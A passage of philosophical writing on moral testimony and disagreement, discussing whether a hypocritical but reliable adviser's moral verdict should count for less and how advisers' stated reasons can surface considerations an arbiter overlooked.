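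Lee and colleagues tentatively suggest one more restriction, which applies only to moral advice. Sally and Bertie are equally reliable moral judges, and both say that eating meat is wrong. Sally avoids meat, while Bertie eats only steak and invests in factory farms. Lee and colleagues find it intuitive that Bertie's testimony should count for less. They propose that moral inquiry aims partly to get people to act well together, and that deferring to Bertie doesn't serve this aim. That might be a reason not to let him influence one's conduct. But if he is as reliable as Sally, his disagreement is as good evidence of a mistake as hers, and the arbiter would be wrong to ignore it when deciding how confident to be.

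Advisers can also explain their verdicts. Turnbull and Sampson point out that someone else's reasons can reveal a consideration you left out, or one you counted that may be irrelevant. If the arbiter's wording drew attention to the lie and away from the patient's fear, an adviser who read a different description might mention the fear. The arbiter could then weigh it without deferring to anyone on whether the nurse acted wrongly.
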